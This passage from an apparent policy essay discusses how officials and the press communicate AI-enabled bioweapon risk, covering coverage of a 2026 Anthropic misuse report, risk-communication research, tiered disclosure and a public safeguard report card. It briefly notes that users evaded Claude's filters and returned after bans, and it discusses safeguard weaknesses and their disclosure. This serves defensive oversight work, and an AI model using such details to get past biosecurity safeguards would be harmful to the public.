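These accounts are compatible if al-Qaeda already wanted weapons of mass destruction and Western warnings turned its leaders towards biology. This is a weaker claim than that the warnings created the ambition, and it depends heavily on Zawahiri's explanation in a single message. American forces never captured him, so they could not question him about it, and a drone strike killed him in 2022.

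The warnings also had benefits. Amid the same concern about bioterrorism, the United States set up a national stockpile of medicines in 1999, and officials drew on it for antibiotics after the anthrax letters. The claim that the weapons were easy to make seems to have impressed Zawahiri, but defenders did not need that claim, and it proved misleading. Al-Qaeda started with only $2,000 to $4,000, and Ahmed never obtained the strain he wanted. Officials can explain that a danger exists and what they are doing about it without saying that the weapons are easy to make. The equivalent claim today would be that a chatbot lets anyone make a biological weapon, which the laboratory trials of novices do not support.

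### How the press reported the five cases

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it left out their institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could endanger them. It said it was withholding the specific biological agents, although it named viruses in its descriptions. Anthropic presented the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers were evading its controls to do dual-use work, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

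The coverage left out much of this caution. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that "scientific researchers used the company's artificial intelligence models to develop biological weapons", though Anthropic had not found this. Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude*, also omitted the doubt from the headline, which ends "to Develop Biological Weapons", but included "possibly" in the summary.

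Other outlets were more careful. The full headline of CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) includes "possible biological weapons development". The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, refers to misuse that "could have supported biological weapons", but the first sentence attributes the activity to "bad actors". The *New York Times* story by Volz explains the uncertainty about intent well, but its opening sentence refers to "several potential plots", and a plot implies an intention that Anthropic had not established.

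TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* presented state support for some of the research as state sponsorship of weapons work, although governments fund a great deal of ordinary virology. The headline of Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* continues with "Iran-linked cases". Those cases concerned influence campaigns, surveillance and naval forces, but someone who read only the headline might think that Iran had used Claude for biology. The article itself separates them from the biology cases and reports that Anthropic alleged no intent to harm.

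The headlines portrayed the scientists too negatively and also overstated how well the safeguards had worked. Anthropic banned the accounts, but words such as "blocked" and "thwarted" wrongly suggest that it stopped the work. Opus 5 had already drafted a whole grant application, the filter had hardly interfered with the toxin research, and the operator of the covert platform was back within days.

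Anthropic bears some of the responsibility. It published the cases in a 154-page document about "threat actors" that also covered spies and fraudsters, and it put the sentence about imminence at the end of the biology chapter. The Associated Press also noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, which gives sceptics a reason to question its motives. A government office could avoid some of these problems by stating the main uncertainty in the title or first sentence of its report. It could also give advance copies to a sceptic such as Gregory Koblentz and to experts who are already alarmed, so that reporters hear from both on the first day.

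### Writing an accurate warning

Guidance on emergency communication, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's, advises officials to tell people what they know, what they don't know and what they are doing to find out. Officials can be tempted to guess when they lack facts. On 4 October 2001, Tommy Thompson, the US health secretary, told reporters that a Florida man's anthrax appeared to be an isolated case, and mentioned that the man had drunk from a stream. The man was the first of five people to die from the anthrax letters.

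In experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces people's trust, as officials may fear. Giving a numerical range with a figure reduced trust only slightly.

The *Washington Examiner*'s sentence could become:

> Anthropic has banned scientists who used Claude for research that could lead to medicines or weapons. It does not know whether any of them meant harm, and it has reported no evidence that anyone made a weapon. It has shared some of its findings with government authorities.

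This is longer and duller than the original. A headline writer with room for one line could use "Anthropic bans scientists over research with possible weapons uses".

Numbers also need to be presented carefully, because an accurate figure can mislead. In 1995 British regulators warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a blood clot. The risk had risen only from about one in 7,000 to two in 7,000, but many women stopped taking the pill. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. A newspaper could make the same mistake with Larch, the invented company whose credible cases rose from 12 to 15. The headline "Bioweapon cases up 25%" would be arithmetically correct, but a rise of three cases may be due to chance.

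Giving a risk as a count of people instead of a percentage helps readers see what the figure refers to, but it can also make the danger more vivid. Paul Slovic and colleagues asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from hospital. When the risk of violence was given as "20%", 21% refused, compared with 41% when it was given as 20 out of every 100 similar patients. Officials should therefore give the count, the total and the period together, and use the same format every year.

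Even a well-presented probability may not calm people if the outcome is frightening. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found that people would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Telling people that an attack is very unlikely may have little effect on those who are picturing an epidemic, and the claim would be hard to justify because nobody knows the probability. Officials should instead explain what protects people and whether they need to do anything.

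### Who should be told what

Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported giving audiences different amounts of detail, depending on their security clearance and legal role. They thought the structure of a risk is often more useful to share than exact values, which are more sensitive and apply to fewer situations. In biosecurity, a DNA supplier needs to know what kind of customer to check again, but not which pathogen a suspect asked about.

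| Audience | What they receive | What officials hold back | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared officials with a role in the case | Names, conversations and evidence from other investigations | Records unrelated to their task | As cases arise |
| AI companies, DNA suppliers and laboratories | Patterns of behaviour, warning signs and kinds of filter failure | Suspects' names, unless the law allows a warning; exact wording that passed a filter, except from the company that has to fix it | Within days or weeks |
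| The public | Totals for all companies, results of referrals, limits of the figures and corrections | Anything that identifies a person or reveals a weakness still open | Yearly |
| People who may be in danger | What has happened, where, and what to do | Technical details of the agent or method | At once |

From 2027, California will publish a yearly anonymised summary of critical safety incidents, but the law requiring it does not cover blocked attempts. A fuller notice could be as short as this example, which uses invented figures: "AI companies referred 31 people to the police. Police found no threat in 24 cases, charged one person and are still investigating six. Companies could not check 30% of conversations, so they may have missed other cases."

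*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes four levels of public disclosure for outside reviews of AI developers: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. The summary would include what access the reviewers had and what limited them, which helps readers decide how far to trust the findings. A summary seems the best choice for a biosecurity office too. Under one possible arrangement, a developer could block publication of the findings, but not of the fact that the review took place or its dates. That may persuade companies to admit reviewers voluntarily, but they should not be able to veto the publication of a government's yearly figures.

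Officials could misuse the term "information hazard" to hide an embarrassing failure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a safeguard for research, which would also suit a government office. A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would have to approve each decision to withhold information. A public log would record the type of material, the members who signed and the date they will reconsider the decision, and outsiders could challenge it. For example, if officials withheld a filter's weakness in March, they might have to publish it in September unless they could show it was still dangerous.

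Some evidence will stay secret for longer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that data on states' use of AI are often classified, and that researchers who study weapons uplift risk breaking national security laws or treaties. The public therefore has to judge the danger from incomplete evidence. When classified material changes the government's assessment, officials can at least announce the change and say how confident they are.

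Urgent warnings should be rare and should tell people what to do. In 2002 the United States introduced a colour-coded terrorism threat scale. The threat level never fell below yellow, the middle of five levels, and most people could do nothing differently when it rose to orange. In 2011 the government replaced the scale with specific alerts with expiry dates. A contaminated product that people may have at home would justify an alert, but an unexplained rise in biology flags would not.

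### A public report card

Yearly totals would not show which models are dangerous. One proposal is a public report card that scores each model on how well it handles useful biology that someone could also use to cause harm, and on how reliably its safeguards stop requests with few legitimate uses. Readers would need both scores because a weak model that answers everything may be less dangerous than a strong one that refuses nine in ten hazardous requests.

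A working version of the second score exists. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with doctorates. When a member of the public asks, models should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144. A public tracker shows how often leading models refuse the first group and answer the second.

Marshall and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit differences between models by questioning several, and a public ranking could show attackers where to start. Testers could reduce this risk by telling a developer about a poor result privately and publishing it after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, as many security researchers do with software flaws. This works less well for open-weight models, because people keep the copies they already downloaded. For those models, a broad grade would inform the public without pointing to particular gaps.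 Testers should also keep some questions secret so that developers can't train a model to pass and the questions don't become a guide to what experts fear.

Publishing each company's number of cases would create a worse incentive, because it would reward companies that look less hard. Suppose two companies each have 100 dangerous users. One employs 50 investigators and finds 60, while the other employs five and finds six. A newspaper would report that the first company has ten times as many dangerous users, and its executives might decide to employ fewer investigators. Participants in the workshop on risk modelling were similarly concerned that, without protection from legal or reputational consequences, people who know of a danger have strong reasons to conceal it.

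Officials could publish case numbers only for the industry as a whole, and compare companies by how well they detect dangerous users. Suppose government testers secretly open 20 accounts at each of two companies and behave like dangerous users. If the first company, which has more investigators, finds 12 of the accounts and the second finds one, the published comparison favours the first. Testers would have to change their methods regularly, or companies would learn to recognise them. Officials should give the second company time to improve before publishing its result, but if it fails again, they should publish the result so that its customers and competitors know.
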